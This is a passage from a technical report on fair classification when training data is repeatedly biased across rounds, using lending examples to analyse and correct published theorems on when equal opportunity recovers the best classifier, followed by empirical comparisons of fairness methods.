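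|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 67.5% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 82.8% | 72.5% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 81.6% | 75.7% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 79.6% |

When the supplier deletes defaults, a lender that trains only for accuracy would accept the whole group from round 2 onwards, instead of refusing it as it would under the original fault. It would lend to the 80 weak applicants, 56 of whom default. In the model, the group is disadvantaged because its records are wrong, but the errors can make its members look either worse or better than they are.

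The 80 percent limit does not depend on how likely anyone is to repay. After ten rounds of deletion, about 52 of the group's original 200 records remain in the file, and nearly all of them belong to people who repaid. A fifth of the file is still listed as defaults, but these are repaid loans whose labels changed too recently for them to have been deleted. Weak applicants now look as reliable as strong ones because the records of weak applicants who defaulted have been deleted.

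Sharma and Deshpande nevertheless state in an infinite-horizon theorem that the biased probability tends to 0 for everyone whenever β_n is below 1. The example with a limit of 0.8 is a counterexample. It doesn't depend on β_p being 1, since β_p = 0.9 and β_n = 0.45 give the same c and therefore the same limit. The formula for constant parameters in their appendix also leads to (1 − ν − c)/(1 − c) when c is below 1 − ν. Their proof covers the lender's cut-off but doesn't derive the limit of the biased probability. In the thesis, Sharma corrects a symbol in the theorem's statement but keeps the claim.

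β_n alone can't determine the answer, because a low β_n means that negative records disappear quickly, which tends to raise the share of positive ones. When β_n = 1, which the theorem treats as a separate case, the probability is certain to tend to 0 if there is any mislabelling, because c is then at least 1 and so above 1 − ν.

Near the boundary between the two cases, the decline can be slow. If ν = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the multiplier is exactly 1 and the reciprocal rises by only 1/9 per round. After ten rounds, strong applicants still appear to repay 45 percent of the time. A slightly lower c would stop the decline above zero, but the limit might still be too low to help the group. The limit is above 1/2 only if c is below 1 − 2ν, which is 0.8 when ν = 0.1. If c is 0.85 instead, everyone in the group ends up with a listed repayment rate of about 33 percent.

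In both cases, the gap between strong and weak applicants' rates of positive labels shrinks. It starts at 60 percentage points and after ten rounds is about 1 point under the original fault and 0.4 points when defaults are deleted. The ranking is still correct, and a lender with unlimited data could recover it. Under the original fault, strong applicants remain three times as likely as weak ones to have a positive label, whereas deletion removes this relative difference.

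If the parameters keep changing, the probabilities may never settle at a fixed value, but they can still converge on one another. After t rounds, the difference between the reciprocals of two group members' probabilities is S times what it was at the start. If S shrinks towards zero, everyone in the group ends up with nearly the same probability, even if that probability keeps changing.

The same fading occurs if labels can also flip from negative to positive, another kind of bias that Sharma and Deshpande describe for a single round. If a positive label flips with probability ε₁ and a negative one with probability ε₀, one round turns η into (1 − ε₁ − ε₀)η + ε₀. Each round multiplies the gaps between applicants by 1 − ε₁ − ε₀ and moves everyone's η towards ε₀/(ε₀ + ε₁). For example, if a third of the listed repayments are changed to defaults each year and a tenth of the listed defaults to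 repayments, everyone's listed repayment rate approaches 23 percent. By round 5, the rate is 27 percent for strong applicants and 23 percent for weak ones.

### A file that also receives new records

All these calculations follow one set of records through t rounds. A real lender would usually add new loans each year and eventually discard old ones, which would limit the damage. Suppose the lender keeps records for five years, adds the same number each year, and mislabels a third of all listed repayments annually. Its file would then contain equal numbers of records that had gone through one, two, three, four and five rounds. The listed repayment rate of strong applicants would settle at about 31 percent, instead of falling to 12 percent after five rounds and continuing to fall.

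The long-run results therefore apply to a process that keeps damaging the same records, or a pipeline that passes them through many stages. They don't show that every lender that retrains annually on faulty data will end up unable to tell its applicants apart. Sharma and Deshpande concede that their models are too simple to represent real historical biases, which result from complex interactions over time.

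### The lender's decisions play no part

Because the bias comes from outside, the equations don't include the classifier. An analyst who knew the parameters could calculate the file's expected contents in year 10 before the lender made its first loan. Fair training therefore can't slow the damage. A lender that recovers h\* in year 3 starts year 4 with the same file as a lender that doesn't.

This independence keeps the mathematics simple. If a record's chance of surviving depended on whether the lender had accepted the applicant, that chance would differ between strong and weak applicants in the same group. The loans still listed as repaid might not be a random sample of the group's repaid loans, and rankings based on the file could be wrong. Bias that depends on the previous round's model remains future work, for which Sharma suggests using performative prediction, the theory of models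 whose deployment changes the distribution they predict.

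## For how many rounds can fair classification still recover the best classifier?

Sharma and Deshpande published an upper limit on the number of rounds after which training under equal opportunity can still recover h\*. The limit is wrong because recovery sometimes fails long before it and sometimes continues long after it. The correct condition follows from their single-round theorem. If the disadvantaged group is small enough, the condition holds after any finite number of rounds.

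### The published limit

Their Theorem 13 lets the bias vary from round to round within fixed bounds. In each round, a record labelled negative survives with probability at least β_n, a record labelled positive survives with probability at least β_p, and a surviving positive label turns negative with probability at most ν, which is below 1/2. As in the single-round theorem, the label noise δ is the same for everyone and the groups have equal base rates. According to the theorem, if the lender recovers h\* after t rounds, then both of these inequalities hold:

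(1 − 2δ)(1 − r)/((1 − δ)r) − δ/(1 − δ) > 1/(β_n)^t − 2(β_p)^t(1 − ν)^t

(1 − 2δ)(1 − r)/(δr) > (1 − ν)^t(β_p)^t(1 − β_p) × [1 − (β_p)^t(1 − ν)^t]/[1 − β_p(1 − ν)] − (β_n)^t/δ − 2

The second inequality, as printed, always holds. The long term on its right-hand side is at most 1/4, so that side is negative, while the left-hand side is positive. Redoing the last step of the proof gives +2 where the paper has −2.

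That leaves the first inequality. Its right-hand side grows with t if β_n is below 1, so it eventually fails. Corollary 14 turns this into a limit on the number of rounds:

t < log K_D / log(1/β_n), where K_D = (1 − 2δ)(1 − r)/((1 − δ)r) − δ/(1 − δ) + 2

The corollary comes from replacing 2(β_p)^t(1 − ν)^t with 2, its largest possible value. For example, if r = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, K_D is about 4.56. If up to a tenth of the group's listed defaults disappear in each round, β_n is 0.9 and t must be below 14.4, so the lender could recover h\* for at most 14 rounds.

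The version that Sharma and Deshpande presented at the ICML conference in 2024 contains the same results, numbered differently. Sharma repeats them in the thesis with the same proof.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The bounds in Theorem 13 give only the worst case for each round. They also allow a file with no bias, in which every record survives with its correct label. From that file the lender recovers h\* after any number of rounds, whatever the bounds are. So an inequality that depends only on the bounds can't be necessary for recovery unless it is always true.

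The same problem appears when t = 1. Suppose r = 0.25, δ = 0.1, β_p = β_n = 0.1 and ν is close to 0, so a single round removes nine in ten of the group's records at random and mislabels almost none. Both expressions in the single-round theorem are about 0.62, so the lender recovers h\*. But the first inequality of Theorem 13 fails, because it requires 2.56 to exceed 9.8, and the corollary requires t to be below 0.66, which rules out even one round.

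The mistake is in how the proof bounds λ, the price on the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The argument runs as follows:

1. The lender can recover h\* only if some λ puts both groups' cut-offs between δ and 1 − δ.
2. For the group with accurate records, this means that λ lies between −(1 − 2δ)(1 − r)q/δ and (1 − 2δ)(1 − r)q/(1 − δ), where q is the base rate.
3. For the disadvantaged group, λ must lie between two other limits, which depend on the bias in all t rounds.
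4. The proof replaces the lower of these limits with a larger number and the upper one with a smaller number, using the worst bias that the bounds allow.
5. It then requires the resulting range to overlap with the range in step 2.

Step 4 makes the disadvantaged group's range narrower than it really is. If the narrowed range overlaps with the other group's range, the real one does too, but the real range may overlap even when the narrowed one doesn't. The argument therefore gives a sufficient condition for recovery, which is stated in the theorem as a necessary one. To get a necessary condition, the proof would have to widen the range.

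The narrowing can be severe. One part of the lower limit is proportional to k_t + f_t − n_t, the share of original positives still in the file minus the share of original negatives. This is never more than 1. The proof replaces it with 1/(β_n)^t − 1, which is already 9 in the one-round test and grows without limit as the rounds continue. (The proof also multiplies a sum by the wrong product in its exact expressions for the two limits, but the final bounds are loose enough to survive this.)

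### The exact condition

Any sequence of rounds has the same effect as one larger round, so the single-round theorem already contains the answer. That theorem uses β_p and ν only in the combination β_p(1 − 2ν). For the combined round, this is equal to u_t = k_t − f_t, the share of original positives that still have the right label minus the share that remain with the wrong one. The lender therefore recovers h\* after t rounds if and only if both of these expressions are positive:

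(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)u_t − δn_t)

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r((1 − δ)n_t − δu_t)

After one round, u_1 = β_p(1 − 2ν) and n_1 = β_n, so the conditions are the same as in the single-round case. The calculation and the theorem it comes from both assume unlimited data and a lender that can use a separate cut-off for each group.

The published multi-round proof contains errors, so here is a way to check the condition without it. h\* divides each group into people it accepts and people it refuses, which gives four blocks. Everyone in a block has the same chance of repaying, so a classifier's accuracy on the file and its true positive rates depend only on the share of each block it accepts, and both are linear in those shares.

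Each classifier gets a score equal to its accuracy on the file plus λ times the difference in true positive rates (the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's). The table shows how accepting a block changes the score, omitting positive factors, which don't affect the sign of the change. In the first row, for instance, a share 1 − δ of the people really repay. The file still lists a fraction k_t of them as having repaid and a fraction f_t as defaulters, along with the real defaulters who remain in the file.

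| Block | Change in accuracy | Change from the constraint | Sign that h\* needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, accepted by h\* | r((1 − δ)u_t − δn_t) | +(1 − δ)λ/q | Positive |
| Disadvantaged, refused by h\* | r(δu_t − (1 − δ)n_t) | +δλ/q | Negative |
| Other group, accepted by h\* | (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) | −(1 − δ)λ/q | Positive |
| Other group, refused by h\* | −(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) | −δλ/q | Negative |

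If one value of λ gives all four rows the right sign, h\* scores higher than any other classifier. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has no gap between its true positive rates, so its score equals its accuracy. h\* is then the most accurate fair classifier on the file.

Adding the rows for the two blocks that h\* accepts cancels λ and leaves the first expression. Adding the other two rows leaves the negative of the second expression. So a suitable λ can exist only if both expressions are positive.

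These conditions are also sufficient. The disadvantaged group's rows require λ to lie between rq(δn_t/(1 − δ) − u_t) and rq((1 − δ)n_t/δ − u_t). The other group's rows give the range in step 2 of the published proof. Both ranges are nonempty when δ is below 1/2, and the ranges overlap exactly when both expressions are positive.

If either expression is zero or negative, refusing everyone or accepting everyone does at least as well as h\* on the file, as in the single-round case.

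The exact condition implies the converse of what Theorem 13 claims about its first inequality. If the inequality holds, the lender recovers h\* under every sequence of rounds within the bounds. The inequality makes the first expression positive because u_t is at least 2(β_p)^t(1 − ν)^t − 1 and n_t is at most 1. It makes the second positive because u_t is at most 1, n_t is at least (β_n)^t, and the sum of (β_n)^t and its reciprocal is at least 2.

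The condition also covers bias that changes every year. After the three different faults in the previous section, k_3 = 1/4, f_3 = 1/3 and n_3 = 3/4, so u_3 is −1/12. With r = 0.2 and the three-grade lender's noise bound of 0.4, the two expressions are 0.09 and about 0.26, so the lender recovers h\* even though u_3 is negative.

### Two lenders

The table compares the published results with the exact condition for two lenders. Both have δ = 0.1, and each lender's bias stays the same from round to round. At the first lender, the disadvantaged group is a quarter of applicants. Each round removes a tenth of the group's records and mislabels 5 percent of the surviving repayments (β_p = β_n = 0.9 and ν = 0.05). At the second, the group is half of applicants, no records disappear, and each round mislabels a tenth of the listed repayments.

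| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 14 | Through round 14 | No limit |
| First inequality of Theorem 13 | Through round 10 | Through round 20 |
| Exact condition | Every round | Through round 20 |

For the first lender, the first expression in the exact condition is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9^t × (1.8 × 0.95^t − 1). It falls to about 0.589 in round 19 and then rises, so it never comes close to zero. The second expression stays above 0.6. Without the constraint, a lender training for accuracy would refuse the whole group from round 12.

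Recovering the best classifier in every round still depends on unlimited data. By round 50, only about one in 2,500 of the group's original repayments is still in the file with the right label, so a lender with a few thousand records would have almost nothing to learn the ranking from.

For the second lender, the first expression simplifies to 0.9^(t+1) − 0.1, which is 0.009 in round 20 and −0.002 in round 21. Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. Each group has 250 good prospects, of whom 225 repay, and 250 poor ones, of whom 25 repay. Accepting the good prospects in the accurate group adds 225 correct decisions and 25 errors, a net gain of 200. In the disadvantaged group, after 20 rounds, the file lists about 27 good prospects as having repaid and 223 as having defaulted, so accepting them produces a net loss of about 195. One round later the loss is about 201, which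 exceeds the gain of 200, so refusing everyone becomes the most accurate fair choice.

The table shows how many errors the resulting classifiers make on the second lender's real applicants.

| Round | Trained for accuracy alone | Trained under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 to 20 | 300 | 100 |
| 21 onwards | 300 | 500 |

The constraint prevents 200 errors per round for 15 rounds, then causes 200 errors per round from round 21 on. Although the bias grows only slightly between rounds 20 and 21, the classifier switches from recovering h\* to refusing all 1,000 applicants.

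Theorem 13's first inequality gives the right answer for this lender because no records disappear and the mislabelling is always at its upper bound, so the actual bias is the worst case. The corollary gives the wrong answer because it drops the term that contains the mislabelling. With β_n = 1, log(1/β_n) is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the number of rounds. If one in a thousand listed defaults also disappeared in each round, the corollary would allow 1,021 rounds, but recovery would fail in round 22.

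Recovery can fail and later return, so there may be no last round of recovery. Suppose the disadvantaged group is 70 percent of applicants and δ is again 0.1, while each round removes a tenth of the group's records and mislabels half of the surviving repayments. The lender recovers h\* in round 1, fails from round 2 to round 10, and recovers it again from round 11. By then only 31 percent of the group's records remain. Nearly all of them have negative labels, but there are too few to outweigh the records of the group with accurate data.

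### When the group is small

The first lender's success doesn't depend on its particular bias. Since u_t can't be below −1 and n_t can't be above 1, the first expression is never less than (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) − r. This is positive if

r < (1 − 2δ)/(2(1 − δ)).

The second expression is at least (1 − r)(1 − 2δ) − rδ, so it is also positive. Below this threshold, the lender recovers h\* after any finite number of rounds, however the bias changes, as long as each round leaves some records of both kinds and doesn't mislabel every repayment.

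Blum and Stangl call the single-round version of this guarantee "strong recovery". Any finite sequence of rounds with survival probabilities above zero and ν below 1 combines into one round of the same kind, so the guarantee applies to the whole sequence without a new proof. At δ = 1/3, the threshold is 1/4, which agrees with the limits Blum and Stangl calculated.

The group needn't be very small if outcomes are predictable, but the threshold falls quickly as noise increases:

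| Noise δ | Largest share r with guaranteed recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.45 | 9% |

No higher threshold would work for every kind of bias. If each round mislabels a fixed share of the listed repayments and removes no records, u_t approaches −1 while n_t stays at 1. Recovery then fails after enough rounds if any group is above the threshold. The second lender's group, at 50 percent, is just above the 44 percent threshold.

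### The original lender

The guarantee does not cover the three-grade lender from the start of the report. At the lender's noise bound of 0.4, the guarantee applies only if the disadvantaged group's share is below 17 percent, and here it is 20 percent. Whether the lender recovers h\* therefore depends on the bias. If its one-in-three fault affects the same records in every round, the lender recovers h\* for four rounds and fails from the fifth round on.

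The result depends on the middling applicants. In the accurate group, 96 of the 160 middling applicants repay and 64 default, so accepting them adds a net 32 correct decisions. After four rounds, the file lists about 5 of the disadvantaged group's 40 middling applicants as repaying and 35 as defaulting, so accepting them loses a net 30 or so, slightly less than the gain from the accurate group. After five rounds the loss is nearly 34, which exceeds that gain, so refusing middling applicants in both groups gives fewer errors on the file.

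Unlike the second lender, this one still accepts strong applicants in both groups. A range of λ values gives this classifier from round 5 onwards, so it is the most accurate fair choice on the file. It makes 280 errors on the real applicants, compared with 240 for h\*. A lender training for accuracy alone would have refused the entire disadvantaged group since round 2 and would make 312 errors. Equal opportunity therefore still reduces errors after recovery has failed, though it refuses the accurate group's middling applicants, 96 of whom would have repaid.

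This failure is also harder to notice. With equal noise for everyone, the best fair classifier is always either h\*, "refuse everyone" or "accept everyone", so a lender whose model accepts some people and refuses others knows it has found h\*. With three grades, the model still makes plausible decisions, and the lender can't tell from its acceptance rates or measured true positive rates that it should be accepting the middling applicants.

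### Demographic parity over many rounds

If repayments and defaults disappear at the same rate in every round, demographic parity recovers h\* in the same rounds as equal opportunity. In that case, h\* still satisfies demographic parity on the file, and in the four-row table the changes from the constraint become +λ for both disadvantaged blocks and −λ for the other two. Adding the same pairs of rows then gives the same two expressions as for equal opportunity. Both lenders in the comparison above meet this condition, so demographic parity works in every round for the first and through round 20 for the second.

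Sharma and Deshpande also give a multi-round theorem for demographic parity, this time presenting their worst-case inequalities as sufficient for recovery, which is the right direction of implication. But the theorem is false because it doesn't require equal survival rates. In the single-round counterexample from Blum and Stangl, the theorem's two expressions are 0.5 and 3, both positive as required, yet h\* violates demographic parity on the file. Sharma corrects the single-round theorem in the thesis but leaves the multi-round one unchanged.

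## What happens as the number of rounds grows without limit?

For an unlimited number of rounds, Sharma and Deshpande assume that the bias has the same strength in every round. Their Theorem 12 has two parts:

- If β_n is below 1, so that some listed defaults disappear in each round, recovery is impossible as t → ∞.
- If β_n = 1, recovery as t → ∞ is possible only if

1 − (1 − 2δ)/((1 − δ)r) < νβ_p/(1 − β_p(1 − ν)) < 1 + (1 − 2δ)/(δr)

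Sharma's thesis repeats both parts of the theorem with the same proof. The claim about β_n below 1 is false, and the inequality for β_n = 1 is true but much too weak. These corrections and the figures that follow are calculated from the exact condition for t rounds. The results are almost the opposite of what the theorem says. If listed defaults keep disappearing, any failure of recovery is temporary, with one exception described below. Permanent failure is mainly a danger when listed defaults don't disappear.

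### When some listed defaults disappear

The proof concerns the cut-off that the lender applies to η in the disadvantaged group. After t rounds, this is

1 / (1 + u_t/n_t + λ/(β_n^t r q))

where λ is again the price on the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Sharma and Deshpande argue that β_n^t shrinks to 0, so the term with λ grows without limit and the cut-off falls to 0. It then can't stay between δ and 1 − δ, as recovery requires.

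That would be correct if λ kept the same positive value forever, but each time the lender retrains, it finds a new λ that makes the true positive rates equal on the current file. If λ shrinks in proportion to β_n^t, the term stays constant.

Each group has a range of λ that leads to h\*. Each end of the disadvantaged group's range is a weighted difference between n_t and u_t. If β_n and β_p(1 − ν) are both below 1, correctly listed repayments and listed defaults, including the mislabelled ones, die out. Then u_t and n_t go to 0, and so do both ends of the range. The other group's range never changes and has 0 in its interior, so the two ranges must eventually overlap.

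The exact condition gives the same answer. As u_t and n_t go to 0, both of its expressions tend to (1 − r)(1 − 2δ), which is positive, so with unlimited data the lender recovers h\* in every sufficiently late round.

This happens because the wrong records lose influence as they disappear. Blum and Stangl require the accurate group to have "large mass" in the data, and the deletions give it that. Once its records dominate the file, departing from h\* in the accurate group loses more accuracy than the lender could gain by fitting the other group's wrong labels, so the accurate group determines the true positive rate. Equal opportunity imposes the same rate on the disadvantaged group, however few of its repayments are still listed, because the constraint compares rates, not numbers of people.

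A simple rule gives a round by which recovery is certain. The lender recovers h\* once the shares of the group's original positives and negatives still in the file are both below

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ)/r.

This also works if the bias changes from round to round.

Even if everyone's listed repayment rate falls to 0, the cut-off on that rate can fall with it, so the lender can still separate good prospects from poor ones. The falling rate is therefore not a reason why recovery must fail, though the theorem also includes it as one.

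The exception is a bias that deletes defaults but no repayments (β_p = 1 and ν = 0). The lender then ends up accepting everyone if the group's share of applicants, r, is above (1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ), which is about 89 percent at δ = 0.1.

### Losing the best classifier and finding it again

Take the second lender from the previous section, with 500 applicants in each group and δ = 0.1. Now let each round mislabel a fifth of the disadvantaged group's listed repayments and delete 1 percent of its listed defaults, so β_p = 1, β_n = 0.99 and ν = 0.2. The three shares are

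- k_t = 0.8^t
- n_t = 0.99^t
- f_t = (0.2/0.19)(0.99^t − 0.8^t)

The first expression in the exact condition is then about 0.4 + 0.924 × 0.8^t − 0.524 × 0.99^t, and the second is never below 0.35. The first falls from 0.010 in round 11 to −0.0007 in round 12 and reaches its minimum of −0.021 in round 17. It then rises to −0.0005 in round 26 and 0.003 in round 27, and keeps rising towards 0.4. Recovery therefore holds through round 11, fails in rounds 12 to 26, and holds in every round from 27 onward.

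The margins are small, so they are worth checking by counting records. The table tracks the disadvantaged group's 250 good prospects. The fourth column adds the net gain of 200 from the accurate group's good prospects.

| Round | Listed as repaid | Listed as defaulted | Net gain from accepting good prospects in both groups | Most accurate fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 25 | 400 | h\* |
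| 11 | 19.3 | 214.1 | 5.2 | h\* |
| 12 | 15.5 | 215.8 | −0.4 | Refuse everyone |
| 17 | 5.1 | 215.4 | −10.3 | Refuse everyone |
| 26 | 0.7 | 200.9 | −0.2 | Refuse everyone |
| 27 | 0.5 | 199.0 | 1.5 | h\* |
| 100 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 104.2 | h\* |

Mislabelling works faster than deletion here. By round 17, nearly 98 percent of the original repayments have lost their correct label, so further mislabelling can do little more harm. Deletion continues to remove the false defaults, and by round 27 it has removed enough of them.

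On the real applicants, the fair classifier makes 100 errors per round through round 11, 500 in rounds 12 to 26, and 100 again from round 27. A lender training for accuracy alone makes 100 errors per round through round 2 and 300 from round 3 onwards. The count stays at 300 because the group's listed repayment rates keep falling and nothing in the lender's training compensates for that.

In this example, the lender can't keep λ fixed. Setting λ to 0.22 gives h\* in round 11. In round 300, the same value would put the disadvantaged group's cut-off at about 0.06, so the lender would accept everyone in that group. The group's true positive rate would be 100 percent, against 90 percent in the other group, which violates equal opportunity. The lender has to choose a lower λ in that round, and any value between about 0.014 and 0.123 gives h\*.

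When recovery returns in round 27, about 391 of the disadvantaged group's 500 records are still in the file. But only 0.24 percent of the group's original positives keep their label, which for a lender of this size is less than one record on average. A lender would need far more data than this for the recovery to happen in practice.

A larger group has to shrink much further before the lender recovers h\* again. If the disadvantaged group were 90 percent of applicants and everything else stayed the same, the lender would recover h\* through round 3, fail from round 4 through round 245, and recover it again from round 246 on. By then about 9 percent of the group's records would remain.

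### The limit itself

Some of the disadvantaged group's records remain after any finite number of rounds, but none remain in the limit. The group's true positive rate on the file would then be zero divided by zero, so equal opportunity would be undefined. Accuracy wouldn't help the lender choose a rule for the group either, because every such rule would produce the same number of errors on a file with none of the group's records.

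"Recovery as t → ∞" can only mean recovery in all sufficiently late rounds, and on that reading the theorem is wrong. A lender with a file of fixed size will eventually have no repayments left to learn from, which could support the theorem's conclusion. But that is a different argument, because the theorem assumes unlimited data in every round.

The late recovery also depends on letting the group shrink. Suppose the lender tries to correct the under-representation by giving the group's remaining records more weight, so that they always count for half of the file. In the example, recovery then fails in every round from round 10 onwards, because the extra weight restores the influence of the false defaults. The correction that Blum and Stangl propose doesn't have this effect, because it gives extra weight only to records with positive labels.

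A file that receives new records may never come near the limit. If the lender adds the same number of loans each year and discards them after five rounds of the same bias, the first expression settles at about 0.39. The lender then recovers h\* every year, since it discards the oldest and most damaged records before they can dominate the file.

### When no listed default disappears

If β_n = 1, a repaid loan that the process mislabels stays in the file as a default forever. Each round, a correctly listed repayment has a chance 1 − β_p of being deleted and a chance β_pν of changing label. Sooner or later one of the two happens to every repayment. The share of original positives that end up permanently recorded as negatives is therefore

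F = νβ_p/(1 − β_p(1 − ν)),

which is the middle term of the theorem's inequality. For example, if each round deletes a tenth of the listed repayments and mislabels a tenth of the rest, F = 0.09/0.19, or about 47 percent. The other 53 percent disappear.

In the long run k_t goes to 0, f_t goes to F and n_t stays at 1, so u_t goes to −F. The second expression in the exact condition stays positive. The first tends to

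(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) − r((1 − δ)F + δ),

and this is positive exactly when

F < (1 − 2δ)/((1 − δ)r) − 1.

The published proof comes within one step of this result. Its next-to-last inequality has (1 − c)/(1 − ν − c) in the middle, with c = 1/β_p. This equals 1 − F, the share of original positives that the process deletes. Subtracting 1 from all three parts should leave −F in the middle, but the printed version has F. Sharma and Deshpande's conference paper has the same sign error, which remains in the thesis.

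The printed inequality holds whenever recovery does, but it rules out very little. With two equal groups and δ = 0.1, the corrected condition requires F to be below 0.78, while the printed one requires F to be between −0.78 and 17, which is true of any share. At this noise level, the printed inequality rules out no value of F unless the disadvantaged group makes up at least 89 percent of applicants. If the group makes up 95 percent, the inequality rules out only values of F up to 0.06, the mildest mislabelling, even though long-run recovery is impossible for any F.

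With β_n = 1, the first expression falls towards its limit in every round. A lender that meets the corrected condition therefore recovers h\* in every round. If F is above the bound, the lender eventually stops recovering h\* and never does so again.

If the process only mislabels repayments, F is 1, because every repayment eventually becomes a listed default. The corrected condition then reduces to r < (1 − 2δ)/(2(1 − δ)). This same condition guarantees recovery for any bias over a finite number of rounds. The earlier lender, with two equal groups and a tenth of listed repayments mislabelled each round, is above that threshold and fails in every round from round 21 on. If the process also deleted a tenth of listed repayments each round, F would fall to 0.47 and the lender would recover h\* in every round. Deleting correct records helps here because a deleted repayment can't become a false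 default later.

Permanent failure is the extreme case of the interruption seen at β_n = 0.99. The next table uses the same two equal groups and the same values of δ = 0.1, β_p = 1 and ν = 0.2, and varies only the share of listed defaults that disappears in each round.

| Listed defaults lost per round | Rounds in which recovery fails |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 1% | 12 to 26 |
| 0.1% | 10 to 227 |
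| 0.01% | 10 to 2,235 |
| None | 10 onwards |

A lender could hardly tell the last two cases apart from its own files, and over any realistic period they have the same effect. In practice, how quickly false defaults leave the file matters more than whether β_n is exactly 1.

A small rate of loss can make a large difference in the case of the original three-grade lender. The lender's one-in-three fault deletes nothing, so recovery fails in round 5 and every later round. If 1 percent of the group's listed defaults also disappeared each year, recovery would still fail in round 5 but return in round 25.

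## What goes wrong with limited data and real training methods?

The conditions for recovery assume unlimited records and a lender that can find the most accurate fair classifier exactly. A real lender has to estimate the disadvantaged group's true positive rate from the repayments still listed in its file, and each round of bias leaves fewer of them. In the example where recovery returns in round 27, the group has 500 members, and by that round the file lists, on average, fewer than one of their repayments.

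### How many records the lender needs

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. If a classifier's true positive rate is T and the file lists m of the group's repayments, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(T(1 − T)/m), with m = k_t q N,

where N is the number of records the group had originally, q is its base rate and k_t is the kept share. For a standard error of s, the lender needs N = T(1 − T)/(s² k_t q) original records, so the requirement grows in proportion to 1/k_t.

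In the round-27 example, h\* has a true positive rate of 90 percent, half of the group repays, and k_t = 0.8^t. Estimating that true positive rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 225 listed repayments.

| Round | Repayments listed for this lender's 500 people | Standard error | Original records needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.1 points | 560 |
| 10 | 27 | 5.8 points | 4,200 |
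| 27 | 0.6 | Usually nothing to measure | 186,000 |

If the lender allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the groups' measured true positive rates, h\* would fail this test by chance about 40% of the time in round 10, even though its underlying true positive rates are equal.

Accuracy is hard to measure too. In round 27, accepting the good prospects in both groups beats refusing everyone by only 1.5 correct decisions on the file, and that difference typically varies by about 11 by chance. The lender would therefore pick the wrong classifier nearly half the time. If the lender waits until round 100, the margin grows to 104, but measuring the true positive rate to within 2 points would then take over two trillion original records.

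Large real datasets have the same problem when positive cases are rare. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built models from 172,345 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities in 2013. Women accounted for 7.6 percent of the operations, and about 1 percent of all patients died within 30 days. The model predicting these deaths had an estimated true positive rate 8.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher.

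### Standard methods on damaged training data

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested how well common fairness methods cope with Blum and Stangl's kinds of bias. They used four public datasets and one synthetic one:

- Adult: 45,000 people, predicting high income, with sex as the group
- Bank Marketing: 41,000 people, predicting who takes out a term deposit, grouped by age
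- COMPAS: 6,000 US defendants, predicting reoffending, grouped by race
- German Credit: 1,000 people, predicting credit risk, grouped by sex
- Synthetic: 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples

The experiments corrupted the training data but not the test data. For missing records, they covered all 100 combinations of β_p and β_n from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Separate runs mislabelled between 0 and 90 percent of the disadvantaged group's positives. Each experiment was repeated five times.

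Pre-processing methods change the training data or its weights, in-processing methods build fairness into training, and post-processing methods adjust a trained model's decisions. The table gives averages from Sharma's thesis over the 100 missing-record settings, for versions of these methods built on logistic regression. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across settings, so a small figure means the method was stable.

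| Method | COMPAS error | COMPAS gap in true positive rates (points) | Adult error | Adult gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 32.4% | 12.6 ± 2.4 | 15.6% | 13.4 ± 11.1 |
| Reweighing (pre) | 32.7% | 12.3 ± 3.7 | 16.0% | 10.9 ± 2.0 |
| Adaptive reweighing (pre) | 39.0% | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 15.6% | 1.9 ± 1.1 |
| Exponentiated gradient (in) | 33.3% | 2.9 ± 2.2 | 16.6% | 1.6 ± 0.8 |
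| Grid search (in) | 33.6% | 16.3 ± 9.6 | 15.6% | 16.9 ± 13.1 |
| Prejudice remover (in) | 65.4% | 24.6 ± 11.8 | 15.6% | 17.2 ± 13.5 |
| Subgroup fairness (in) | 41.0% | 9.7 ± 8.2 | 41.2% | 6.4 ± 8.7 |
| Equalized odds (post) | 37.0% | 4.4 ± 2.1 | 18.4% | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| Calibrated equalized odds (post) | 34.3% | 17.1 ± 9.2 | 18.3% | 8.8 ± 6.3 |
| Reject option (post) | 41.5% | 3.8 ± 1.9 | 19.9% | 2.7 ± 1.8 |

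Sharma and colleagues single out reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient as stable under all three kinds of damage. But a stable method can be consistently unfair. On COMPAS, reweighing leaves almost the same gap as logistic regression alone. Results also depend heavily on the dataset. Prejudice remover misclassifies most COMPAS defendants but has the lowest error on the synthetic data, at 2.2 percent.

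The experiments damage the data only once, but they are relevant to repeated bias because many rounds of damage combine into one. The harshest setting keeps a tenth of the positive records, which is like losing a tenth of the remaining ones in each of 22 rounds. However, no experiment combines missing records with mislabelling, as the multi-round theory does. The experiments also can't show recovery on the public datasets, because nobody knows h\* for them and the test labels may themselves be wrong.

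### Why reweighing is stable

Reweighing gives each record a weight that depends only on its group and label:

W(y, a) = Pr(Y = y) Pr(A = a) / Pr(Y = y, A = a)

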